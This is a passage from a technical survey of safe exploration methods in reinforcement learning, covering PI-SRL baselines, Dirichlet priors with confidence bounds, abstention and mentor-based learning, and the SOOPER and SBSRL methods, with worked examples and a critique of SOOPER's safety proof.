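All the grids so far had two dimensions. With 20 cells along each dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 400 states and a six-dimensional one has 64 million. The agent must store bounds for every state and search for safe routes among them, so updating the estimates in constant time helps little. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* describes grid-based methods as impractical above three dimensions.

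It also describes a variant that avoids the grid. Each measurement certifies a ball around the measured point, and the agent uses standard optimisation software to search for its next point inside these balls. This works when the agent can jump to any certified point, but an agent that has to travel would also need a safe route between points.

Even without a grid, the number of measurements grows quickly with the dimension of the state. If each measurement certifies a ball of radius 0.1, covering a unit square takes at least 32 measurements, and covering a six-dimensional unit cube takes at least 190,000. A helicopter with a twelve-dimensional state would need far more, unless more structure is known than a single limit on the slope.

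## Avoiding dangers not yet seen: priors, baselines and abstention

A certified safe set can grow only where measurements give warning of danger. An agent crossing a frozen lake gets no warning if the ice holds firm until it breaks, and a short argument shows that no learning rule can do much in that case.

Suppose the agent must try one of n new actions, exactly one of which is fatal, and has no information to tell them apart. Under any rule, the probabilities of picking each action add up to 1, so at least one action is picked with probability 1/n or more. If that action is the fatal one, the agent dies with probability at least 1/n. Picking uniformly at random makes the probability of death exactly 1/n whichever action is fatal, so no rule has a better worst case.

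A risk measure can only shift probability from one action to another, and without data about any of them, nothing directs that shift toward the safer ones. Gehring and Precup's controllability, for example, starts at the same value for every untried action. Whether different starting values would help or hurt depends on which actions are dangerous.

The danger also grows with repeated choices. After m choices of this kind, the chance of survival is at most (1 − 1/n)^m under some arrangement, which is less than one in a thousand for ten choices between two actions. If the agent must eventually try every action, as the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires, it is certain to take the fatal one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents the broader result that a dangerous environment will sooner or later destroy or incapacitate any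 agent guaranteed to become optimal everywhere.

In their survey, García and Fernández object that risk-directed methods don't detect danger in the early steps, and they list the same drawback for worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives. An estimator that learns faster can't fix this, because the 1/n bound holds for every estimator. Yang's *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that ensuring safety during training is impossible without prior knowledge.

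Better estimators reduce the damage. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a neural network to overestimate each action's chance of failure, and proves a bound on the probability of failure throughout training. Some failures still happen, mainly because the network is inaccurate early in training, and the theory doesn't fully account for that error.

The 1/n argument holds only if the agent must try one of the actions and can't tell them apart. Keeping an agent away from a danger it has never met therefore requires giving it either information about the actions or an alternative to trying one of them.

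### PI-SRL: a baseline for unfamiliar states

PI-SRL, short for Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning, starts with a baseline policy that performs the task safely but not well. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for tasks with continuous states and actions. The agent keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state sᵢ, the action to take there and an estimated value. The risk of a state s depends only on its distance from the nearest case:

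$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert s - s_i \rVert < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold θ is the average distance between successive states when the baseline runs alone. The agent acts on its memory in a state with risk 0, and the baseline takes over in a state with risk 1.

The agent doesn't have to learn this measure from bad outcomes. The measure counts the agent's ignorance as danger, so it gives the most warnings at the start of learning, when a learned risk measure gives none.

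In the first of two training steps, the agent learns to imitate the baseline. In a simulated helicopter task, an agent trained only on recordings of the baseline still crashed constantly after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases. García and Fernández explain that small copying errors add up and carry the helicopter into states that no case covers. PI-SRL instead lets the agent fly using the cases it already has, gives control to the baseline in every unknown state, and stores what the baseline does there. The agent then flew without crashing, with fewer than 50,000 stored cases.

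In the second step, the agent tries to improve on the baseline by adding random noise to the actions in its memory. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, controls how much risk it takes. The agent updates its memory only after episodes whose total reward comes within 5% of the best so far, so bad episodes don't degrade the policy. After such an episode, it replaces an old action with the noisy one if the noisy action's TD error was positive, and adds the states where the baseline supplied the action as new cases. The known region therefore moves towards better behaviour over time.

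In the helicopter task, the baseline earned about −78,000 per episode. García and Fernández ran each setting ten times for 5,000 episodes. With σ = 0.0009, the agent averaged about −36,000 and never crashed. With σ = 0.009, it averaged about −15,100, close to the −13,900 of a near-optimal policy, but it sometimes crashed. The method that won the helicopter contest at a 2009 reinforcement-learning competition evolves neural networks from safe controllers. It did slightly better, at about −14,300, but crashed significantly more often.

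Over 50,000 episodes with the smaller noise, the agent more than halved the baseline's penalty and had no accidents. This is much better evidence on safety than Law's or Gehring and Precup's experiments provide, but at 95% confidence it is still compatible with a crash rate as high as one in about 17,000 episodes.

The same experiments illustrate the early-steps objection. García and Fernández also tested Geibel and Wysotzki's method, which learns the probability of ending in an error state, and gave it the same safe initial policy. In the helicopter task, it needed about 3,000 episodes to learn the risk and crashed more often than PI-SRL at every setting. In a pole-balancing task, it needed about 6,000 episodes. In a business simulator where failure meant bankruptcy, it never learned the risk, because there were too few bankruptcies to learn from.

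### Where the baseline stops protecting

No theorem limits accidents in the second step of PI-SRL. García and Fernández consider it completely safe only if the agent stops after imitating the baseline. They suggest starting with a very small σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the amount of damage is high. With real helicopters, waiting for high damage would mean destroying some of them.

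Distance also gives no information about what lies beyond the known region. García and Fernández acknowledge that if the edge of that region coincides with the edge of a cliff, the agent will often explore over it. In the helicopter task, the known states were far from a crash from the start, but in pole-balancing some were close to failure. At the highest useful noise level in pole-balancing, 126 of 243 failures occurred in the first third of training, before the known region had contracted towards the centre.

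*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) objects to PI-SRL's assumption that nearby states are similarly safe, since this is not always true. The certified-set methods make the same kind of assumption through the Lipschitz constant L, but PI-SRL sets its threshold θ from the baseline's typical step length, which may be unrelated to how quickly danger increases. If θ is too large, the agent relies on its memory in states where it shouldn't.

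Even a well-chosen threshold may trigger the switch too late, because the agent acts alone right up to the threshold and the baseline must then recover from whatever situation the agent has reached. In their survey, García and Fernández concede this and describe a successor, PR-SRL, in which the probability of following the baseline rises smoothly with distance.

The baseline's safety also depends on conditions staying the same. In a car-parking task, the agent learned to imitate the baseline under random steering disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it had no collisions. When García and Fernández raised the standard deviation to 0.3, the car kept hitting the wall even though the agent took no exploratory risk (σ = 0), because the stronger disturbances pushed it out of the region where its cases were reliable.

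### A prior over what each action does

Mitta and colleagues use a prior instead of a baseline. Their agent can see which states within a few steps of it are unsafe, but it doesn't know exactly where its actions lead. It starts with prior beliefs about the transitions and updates them with experience.

A Dirichlet prior assigns a positive number α(s′) to each possible next state s′ of an action. These numbers act as counts of imaginary observations. Each time the action leads to s′, the agent adds 1 to α(s′). It estimates the probability of reaching s′ as α(s′) divided by the sum of α over all possible next states.

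From these estimates, written p̄, the agent computes the risk of entering an unsafe state within m steps. It works backwards from a horizon of 0, where the risk is 1 for a visible unsafe state and 0 for any other:

$$\bar\rho^{\,n+1}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bar\rho^{\,n}(s'), \qquad \bar\rho^{\,n}(s) = \min_a \bar\rho^{\,n}(s,a)$$

Unsafe states have a risk of 1 at every horizon. Taking the minimum means that the agent expects to act as safely as it can after the first action. Mitta and colleagues compare this to a beginner flying a remote-controlled helicopter who tries something slightly new and then lands immediately.

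An expected risk of 5% after three observations is less reassuring than the same figure after three thousand. The agent therefore also estimates the variance V̄ of its belief about the risk, by treating the risk as a linear function of the transition probabilities near their current estimates. It then calculates

$$\Phi = \bar\rho^{\,m}(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{\bar V\,C}{1-C}}$$

Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance, lets the agent be at least 100 × C% confident that the true risk is no higher than Φ. The agent rules out every action whose Φ exceeds a limit Φ_max and chooses among the rest by Boltzmann sampling on their Q-values.

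The main test used three priors in a slippery grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay. The chosen action succeeds 96% of the time, and each of the other four outcomes has a 1% chance. The table shows the formulas applied to a single step next to one unsafe cell, with C set to 0.9 for illustration.

| Prior | α for the intended outcome | α for each other outcome | Expected risk | 90% bound Φ |
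|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Weak | 12 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Strong | 96 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The strong prior has the correct mean. The other two overestimate the danger, and their bounds are far higher still.

### What the confidence bound covers

The bound applies to the risk the agent believes it faces, so it is only as reliable as the prior. Suppose the agent has the strong prior, but the true chance of slipping into the unsafe cell is 10%. After 80 tries and about eight falls, its expected risk would be (1 + 8)/(100 + 80), or 5%, half the true value.

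The required confidence C also falls towards 0 as the agent revisits a state. This lets the agent try actions it was unsure about, but it eventually compares only their expected risk with the limit. If no action passes the test, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call safety mode and takes the action with the lowest expected risk, even if that risk exceeds the limit.

Mitta and colleagues prove that the risk estimate converges to the true risk and that the estimated variance correctly describes its error. But the theorem assumes that the agent takes every reachable action infinitely often. An agent that rules out dangerous actions doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the safe explorer that uses the estimate.

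### Results by prior and limit

The agent had to cross a narrow bridge in the 20-by-20 grid without entering an unsafe cell. It could see two steps ahead and calculated risk over two steps. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, entered an unsafe cell or had taken 400 steps. The table gives averages over ten agents.

| Method | Limit Φ_max | Episodes | Crossings | Unsafe entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
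| Uninformative prior | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative prior | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak prior | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak prior | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Strong prior | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Strong prior | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | – | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

Every version entered unsafe cells far less often than Q-learning, which entered them in two out of three episodes. The version with the weak prior and the strict limit entered them about once in a thousand episodes.

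The strong prior led to more unsafe entries than the weak one at the same limit, although it was more accurate. With the weak prior, the agent estimates a 6% chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe cell, so it keeps a cell's distance. With the strong prior, it correctly estimates the chance at 1% and often moves right beside unsafe cells. The problem was the limit of 0.01, which was too high for an agent that passes so many unsafe cells. The weak prior led to fewer unsafe entries because it happened to overestimate the risk.

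With the uninformative prior, tightening the limit from 0.33 to 0.01 raised the share of episodes that ended in an unsafe cell from 11% to 28%. In the first 500 episodes, these agents crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times. Near an unsafe cell, every action looked riskier than 1%, so the agent entered safety mode, where it picked an action at random because all of them looked equally risky.

Suppose the agent picked "stay" and nothing happened. If it looks one step ahead and has one unsafe neighbour, the expected risk of staying drops from 1/5 to 1/6, while every other action remains at 1/5. Staying now looks safest, so the agent repeats it and never learns that moving away is just as reliable. Mitta and colleagues found that an agent had spent far more time in one cell beside the danger than anywhere else, waiting there until it slipped.

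A strict limit can stop exploration with a more informative prior too. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, agents with the weak prior and a limit of 0.01 crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes. They entered unsafe cells 14.5 times and ran out of time in almost all the other episodes. Raising the limit to 0.33 increased crossings to 444.7 and unsafe entries to 38.9. Mitta and colleagues suggest the strict limit was the cause. If the prior puts a necessary action above the limit, the agent never tries it and so never gets the data that would correct the prior. They consider this intended behavior, since any safety guarantee may leave part of the world unexplored.

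### Looking further ahead in Pacman

The other test was a small Pacman maze, where the agent had to collect two pieces of food before a ghost caught it. The ghost moved towards the agent 90% of the time and at random otherwise. The agent had an uninformative prior and a limit of 0.33, and training stopped once its overall success rate passed 75%. When the agent looked two steps ahead, it needed 311 episodes, and the ghost caught it 77 times. When it looked three steps ahead, it needed 275 episodes and failed in 68. Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes.

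The longer horizon helped the agent reach the target sooner but didn't make a typical episode safer. Both agents failed in about 25% of their episodes, which the stopping rule more or less ensured. Each horizon had only one run. Mitta and colleagues add that a longer horizon raises all risk estimates, so lowering the limit might have had the same effect.

Dozens of failures are a lot for a method meant to keep training safe. The agent could see the ghost from three steps away, but its prior contained no information about how the ghost moved, so it had to learn this by playing.

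### Declining to act

An agent can also avoid the 1/n problem by trying none of the actions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies this option in a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which the agent's actions don't affect what it faces next. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, which is a list of n numbers, and either abstains or commits to an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs.

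Abstaining always earns exactly 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut make these further assumptions:

- The inputs are independent draws from one fixed, unknown distribution.
- The expected reward of committing, r(x), changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the agent knows L.
- Committing is worthwhile at the origin, which stands for a completely familiar input, so r(0) > 0.
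- The noise in the rewards rarely takes extreme values, and the agent knows its scale σ.

The assumptions about L and the origin imply that the expected loss at distance d from the origin is less than L × d, so losses are unbounded only because inputs can be arbitrarily far away. Earlier methods with a safe fallback action usually assume instead that the harm per step has a fixed limit and that the fallback meets the safety constraint with a known margin.

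The agent draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). After k commits in a cube, with average reward μ̂, it stops committing there for good if

$$\hat\mu + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

Here γ(k) is the margin for statistical error, which is infinite before the first commit and shrinks like 1/√k. The last term covers the variation of the reward within a cube. Inside the ball, the agent is therefore optimistic and commits until the data show that committing is harmful, so its caution comes only from the choice of radius.

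With a million rounds, one-dimensional inputs and L = σ = 1, the radius is 13.8. If the unspecified constant in γ is also 1, the agent commits up to about three times in a cube where the average loss is 10, and up to about 230 times in one where it is 1. So the rule allows repeated harm of limited size and avoids only the extreme losses further out.

### What the regret theorem promises

Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of order

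$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}\,(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\cdot\Pr\big(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\big)$$

The first term is the regret from learning inside the ball. The second is the reward the agent gives up by abstaining outside it, at most 1 per round. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to 0.

An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T over T rounds, because committing never earns more than 1 per round in expectation. If L + σ² and the hidden constant are both 1, the bound's first term falls below T only after about 24 million rounds for one-dimensional inputs and about 10²⁰ rounds for two-dimensional ones. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the bound can be close to linear and is most meaningful when the inputs have few dimensions.

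They also prove that some caution is necessary. If the distance of the inputs from the origin has an infinite mean, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. This result applies to standard bandit algorithms because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution is not always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and committing always earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − LT in a second. An agent that never commits loses T in the first world, while an agent that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the second. The agent can't tell the worlds apart before its first commit, so no algorithm can guarantee a regret that grows more slowly than T. This is the 1/n argument with an added option to abstain, which is safe but gives the agent no information.

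The theorem also doesn't cover fatal errors. Liaw and Plaut note that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given T, since any finite loss becomes negligible over enough rounds, but a helicopter that crashes has no further rounds. Abstaining must also be safe, which it isn't for a helicopter in mid-air.

### Asking a mentor

The agent could find out which of the two worlds it is in by asking a single question of someone who knows the right action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to Markov decision processes with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states. The agent can consult a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. Its regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so it asks for help less and less often.

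*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) compares such results with methods that don't use help. Those methods assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, observes the safety costs and gets periodic resets. Even then, in this setting, their regret bounds imply only that the average chance of catastrophe per step goes to zero, while a mentor's help allows a guarantee that the total chance goes to zero. For example, if the chance per step is 1/√T over T steps, the average goes to zero as T grows, but a million steps would lead to about a thousand catastrophes.

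According to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments. The paper instead proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause a catastrophe that its mentor would never cause, and that the probability of the agent asking for help falls to zero. The strength of this guarantee depends on how much weight the agent's prior gives to the true environment. Letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent takes over can increase that weight.

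## Safety under every plausible model in continuous control

PI-SRL gives control to its baseline in any unfamiliar state, without checking whether the baseline can still recover from there. An agent that has learned a model of its own dynamics can check this before it acts. Since the learned model may be wrong, the agent should check whether the baseline can recover under every model consistent with the data. Recent methods try to do this for cars and robots, whose states and actions are continuous.

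These methods assume that the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,a_t) + w_t$$

where f is an unknown function and w is random noise. After n episodes, the agent has an estimate μₙ of f and a measure σₙ of its model uncertainty. It considers a function f̃ plausible if, for every state and action,

$$|\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

If the model predicts a speed of 2.0 with σ = 0.1 and β = 3, plausible predictions range from 1.7 to 2.3. The set of plausible models is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the true function f in every episode. This is a strong condition because a single state where the true value lies outside the plausible range violates it, even if the agent has never visited that state.

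A policy π is then safe under every plausible model if

$$\max_{\tilde f \in \mathcal F_n} J_c(\pi,\tilde f) \le d$$

where 𝓕ₙ is the set of plausible models, J_c the expected total cost of an episode and d the budget. In a small grid, an agent could find the maximum by working backwards from the last step and assuming the worst plausible next state each time. With continuous states, it would have to repeat this search at infinitely many points, and again for every policy it considers. Practical methods therefore need a substitute for the exact maximum.

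*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is an important predecessor of the 2026 methods. Its agent starts with some policies already known to be safe. It certifies a new policy if a certified one has a worst-case cost far enough below the budget to cover the possible difference in cost between the two. The formula for that difference is very cautious. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and both the cost and the next state change by at most 1 per unit of action. From a policy whose worst-case cost is 5 below the budget, the agent can then certify only policies whose actions differ from that policy's by at most about 0.00005.

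For a fixed number of episodes, the ActSafe agent ignores the reward and follows the certified policy that it expects to yield the most information. It starts maximising reward only after these episodes. The theory guarantees safety throughout and a near-optimal policy at the end, but the agent may perform badly until then.

### Switching while the fallback policy can still cope

A method named SOOPER, from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, removes the separate exploration phase. It needs a fallback policy that is safe but mediocre, which might come from a simulator or from old recordings. At step t, the learning policy proposes an action aₜ. The agent takes it if

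$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

and otherwise follows the fallback policy. The first term is the discounted cost that the agent has actually incurred in this episode. The second is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and hands over to the fallback policy right afterwards.

To avoid searching for the worst model, the agent predicts future states with its best guess μₙ and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step:

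$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

Here the agent takes action a first, and the fallback policy chooses all later actions. If λ is large enough, this estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model, and the agent can learn the estimate with ordinary temporal-difference updates.

Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.9, and a car has made three moves that cost 0, 1 and 1. Its discounted cost so far is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. For the proposed action, the model predicts a further cost of 3, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. Both are multiplied by γ³ = 0.729. The table compares this case with two variations.

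| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Penalty | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in learning | 1.71 | 2.19 | 1.46 | 5.36 | Fallback policy |
| More data, penalty halved | 1.71 | 2.19 | 0.73 | 4.63 | Learner |
| Early in learning, no cost so far | 0 | 2.19 | 1.46 | 3.65 | Learner |

The learner thus gains freedom as the model improves. It also gains freedom when it has been lucky, which matters for the guarantee.

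### What the safety theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues state that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. Besides calibration, they assume the following:

- The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance at every step.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change at limited rates, and the agent knows the limits.
- The agent knows a bound on the norm of the dynamics, as in the Gaussian-process methods for certified safe sets.
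- The fallback policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible before learning starts. In every state, it also costs no more than the best policy that respects the budget.

The last condition may permanently keep the learner out of a gap where the fallback policy would hit something, even if the best route runs through that gap. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that in that case SOOPER converges only to the best policy from which the fallback policy can still take over safely.

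The theory also requires a large λ. With γ = 0.99, a one-dimensional state, β = 2, a noise level of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, λ is 3,960. A model uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 4 to the cost of each step, four times the actual maximum.

### Where the proof goes wrong

In the proof, the learner takes its own action only after checking that handing control to the fallback policy right afterwards would keep the expected total below d. If the next test fails, the fallback policy takes over, and the previous test has already accounted for its cost. The proof also requires the fallback policy to stay in control until the end of the episode, but the published pseudocode repeats the test at every step.

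The previous test averages over all possible next states, but the fallback policy takes over mainly in the bad ones, while in the good ones the learner continues and takes new risks. The proof is therefore wrong to use the average over all next states as a bound on the cost in the states that trigger the switch.

Suppose the budget is 1 and γ is 0.99. Driving close to a line earns a high reward, but each time there is a 9% chance that noise pushes the car across, at a cost of 10. The fallback policy can always drive on at no further cost. The learner knows all of this exactly, so the model set is calibrated and the uncertainty penalty is 0. Before the first such move, the test gives 0.99 × 0.09 × 10 = 0.89, which is below 1, so the learner drives close to the line. If the car doesn't cross, the cost so far is still 0 and the learner passes the next test too.

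After 20 such moves, the probability that the car has crossed the line is 85%. The expected discounted cost of an episode is about 9, nine times the budget. The theorem is therefore false as stated, even with a perfect model, because the test counts a risky move against the agent only if the move turns out badly.

One remedy would be to deduct the expected extra cost of each gamble from the budget when the agent takes it, whatever the outcome. The first move near the line would use up 0.89, leaving too little for a second. The published argument works if every action has only one possible result, because the next state is then the one the test evaluated. How much the flaw matters in practice depends on how random the dynamics are.

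Even a correct version would bound only the expected cost, so a policy could satisfy it and still end a small share of episodes in disaster. Discounting weakens the bound further. With γ = 0.99 and 60 decisions a second, a crash ten seconds into an episode counts only 0.24% as much as an immediate one.

### Rewarding the learner for avoiding the switch

SOOPER trains the learner on imagined episodes inside its model, where crashes do no damage. When the switching test fails, the imagined episode ends and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 20 and another sequence of actions passes the tests and earns 30, the learner learns that avoiding the switch earns more reward.

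The learner also gets an exploration bonus proportional to σₙ. It has two purposes, which the formula for the learner's objective keeps apart:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big]$$

Here r̃ is the reward in the imagined episode, including the final reward. One part of the bonus draws the agent to places where it might find more reward, and the other to places where new data would reduce the pessimistic cost estimate, so that more actions pass the test. An agent that looked only for reward might never collect the data it needs before it is allowed to use the best policy.

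Because the agent pursues reward from the start, Wendl and colleagues can bound its regret throughout learning. After N episodes, the regret is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the data can reveal about the dynamics. If Γ were fixed at 10, this expression would be smaller than N only after 10 million episodes, ignoring the hidden constant.

That constant can be extremely large. The proof requires the fallback policy to act with some randomness, so that it occasionally tries actions similar to those of the best policy. For two controls that each range from −1 to 1, and a fallback policy with a standard deviation of 0.1, the constant contains the factor e⁴⁰⁰. The regret proof also relies on the safety theorem, so it has the same flaw.

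### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, such as a wrong pole length, and then let the agents learn under the true dynamics. The five simulated tasks included balancing a pole on a cart, walking and driving. They compared their method with SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two constrained learners that don't guarantee safety during training. All methods started from the same fallback policy.

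Over five runs per task, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning in all five tasks. Its final reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed within the budget. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when it controlled the cart from camera images, and when its fallback policy came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision increased with the car's kinetic energy. In five runs, the car learned to earn roughly twice the reward of its fallback policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget. A second version, with a fallback policy learned from about ten minutes of driving data, also improved without exceeding the budget.

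In a version of SOOPER where imagined episodes no longer ended at the switch to the fallback policy, the learner got no signal that it was relying on that policy and kept incurring high costs. In a navigation task where the goal had been made smaller, learners that started from scratch failed within 200 episodes, even with a fallback policy to protect them. An agent that started from the old policy and used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER, so a good fallback policy speeds up learning as well as limiting damage.

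SOOPER also tolerated random disturbances of up to 0.25 in controls that range from −1 to 1, although this noise didn't match the Gaussian assumption. In the cart task, the agent stayed within the budget more reliably with a larger λ and earned more reward with a smaller one.

These results are encouraging, but they are about average cost. Unless stated otherwise, Wendl and colleagues estimated it from batches of 128 episodes, so a crash in one episode adds less than 1% of its cost to the average. They don't report how many episodes ended in a crash. The flaw in the proof didn't show up in the averages, which suggests that these tasks offered few profitable gambles like the one near the line.

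### Checking a finite number of models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the worst-case search with random sampling. Their method, SBSRL, draws M complete functions from a Gaussian process before learning starts. Each is one possible version of the dynamics. The agent may follow a policy only if it is cheap enough in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad \text{for } m = 1,\dots,M$$

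After each episode, the agent clips every sampled function to the band of plausible values. If the set is calibrated, clipping can only move a sample closer to the true function.

The samples don't have to include the worst plausible model. It is enough if one of them lies within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, and the margin Δ_ζ covers the remaining difference:

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

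Here d_x is the number of state dimensions, T the number of steps in an episode, C_max the largest cost per step and σ_w the noise level. T appears squared because each of the T steps adds a small error, and each error can affect the cost of all later steps.

The safety proof takes one line. If f^ζ is the sample close to the true dynamics f, any permitted policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi,f) \;\le\; J_c(\pi,f^\zeta) + \Delta_\zeta \;\le\; d - \Delta_\zeta + \Delta_\zeta \;=\; d$$

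This holds for all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where one δ bounds the probability that calibration fails and the other bounds the probability that no sample is close enough. The proof avoids SOOPER's problem because the agent follows a single policy for the whole episode, so the expected cost includes every risk that the policy takes.

The theorem requires Gaussian noise and a known bound B on the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and a prior guess. It also requires prior knowledge sufficient to show that at least one policy's cost is below the budget by more than Δ_ζ under every dynamics function plausible at the start. Vignola and colleagues state that the result limits only expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget.

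### How many samples are enough

With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the samples is within ζ of the truth if

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \varphi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

The function φ describes how hard it is to get a close match by chance. A random function from the Gaussian process with mean 0 stays within ζ of 0 everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ζ)). The term B²/2 accounts for the added difficulty of matching a function that departs from the prior guess. Since all d_x dimensions have to match at once, the number of samples grows exponentially with d_x. With B = 2, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 0.05, the number grows as follows:

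| State dimensions | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 444 |
| 2 | about 66,000 |
| 7 (as for the race car) | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |

Even these figures are probably too low. With 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1, a noise level of 0.1 and one dimension, the margin Δ_ζ is 100,000 times ζ. Keeping the margin to 1 requires a sample that matches the true dynamics to within 0.00001 everywhere, which would make φ much larger than 3. A looser match needs fewer samples but a wider margin, which may rule out every policy. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but found that far fewer were enough in practice.

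### Exploration as a constraint

SBSRL has no exploration bonus. In each episode, the agent maximises the reward its best-guess model predicts, subject to the safety constraints and one more condition:

$$J_{\sigma}(\pi,\mu_n) \ge d_\sigma$$

The left-hand side of the constraint is the total model uncertainty that the agent expects to encounter during the episode. If the most rewarding policy already passes through enough uncertain states, the constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, the agent must give up some reward to learn more. An exploration bonus always competes with the reward, so its weight needs careful tuning, while this constraint takes effect only when the agent would otherwise learn too little.

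This condition also determines when the agent stops exploring. If no permitted policy meets the threshold, the agent is already fairly certain about everything it could safely do, so it drops the condition and keeps the most rewarding permitted policy. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after at most on the order of Γ³/ε² episodes, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward and Γ again measures how much the data can reveal. The final policy's reward is within ε of that of the best policy that stays under the budget by a small margin and that the agent can reach through gradual, safe changes.

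The last condition can exclude good policies. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side and starts with a policy that passes on the left. If every gradual change to a policy that passes on the right goes through policies that hit the obstacle, the guarantee covers only the left-hand routes.

The limit on the number of episodes is far too high to be useful. With 100 steps, rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a noise level of 0.1, β = 2, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, the proof's expression for it exceeds 10¹⁸. With these settings, the theoretical threshold d_σ is 0.00025 for a whole episode, so the condition would rarely affect the agent until its model was extremely accurate. Vignola and colleagues instead choose the threshold by hand and keep it constant. When they set it too high, the agent soon could not find a policy that met it, switched the condition off and behaved like an agent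 that doesn't explore.

### SBSRL in simulation and on the same kind of car

The first experiments used Gaussian processes for two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the best-guess model exceeded the budget in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy faster than ActSafe, which only explored for its first three or five episodes.

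Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of drawing 30 samples, with five runs for each. The table shows the mean reward in the final episode, where values closer to 0 are better. It also shows the mean of the largest excess over the budget among the five test drives in each episode.

| Sampling method | Pendulum reward | Pendulum excess | Cart reward | Cart excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions, clipped as data arrive | −190.3 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |
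| New functions after each episode | −195.6 | 0 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| New random error at every step | −185.5 | 0 | −274.8 | 0 |

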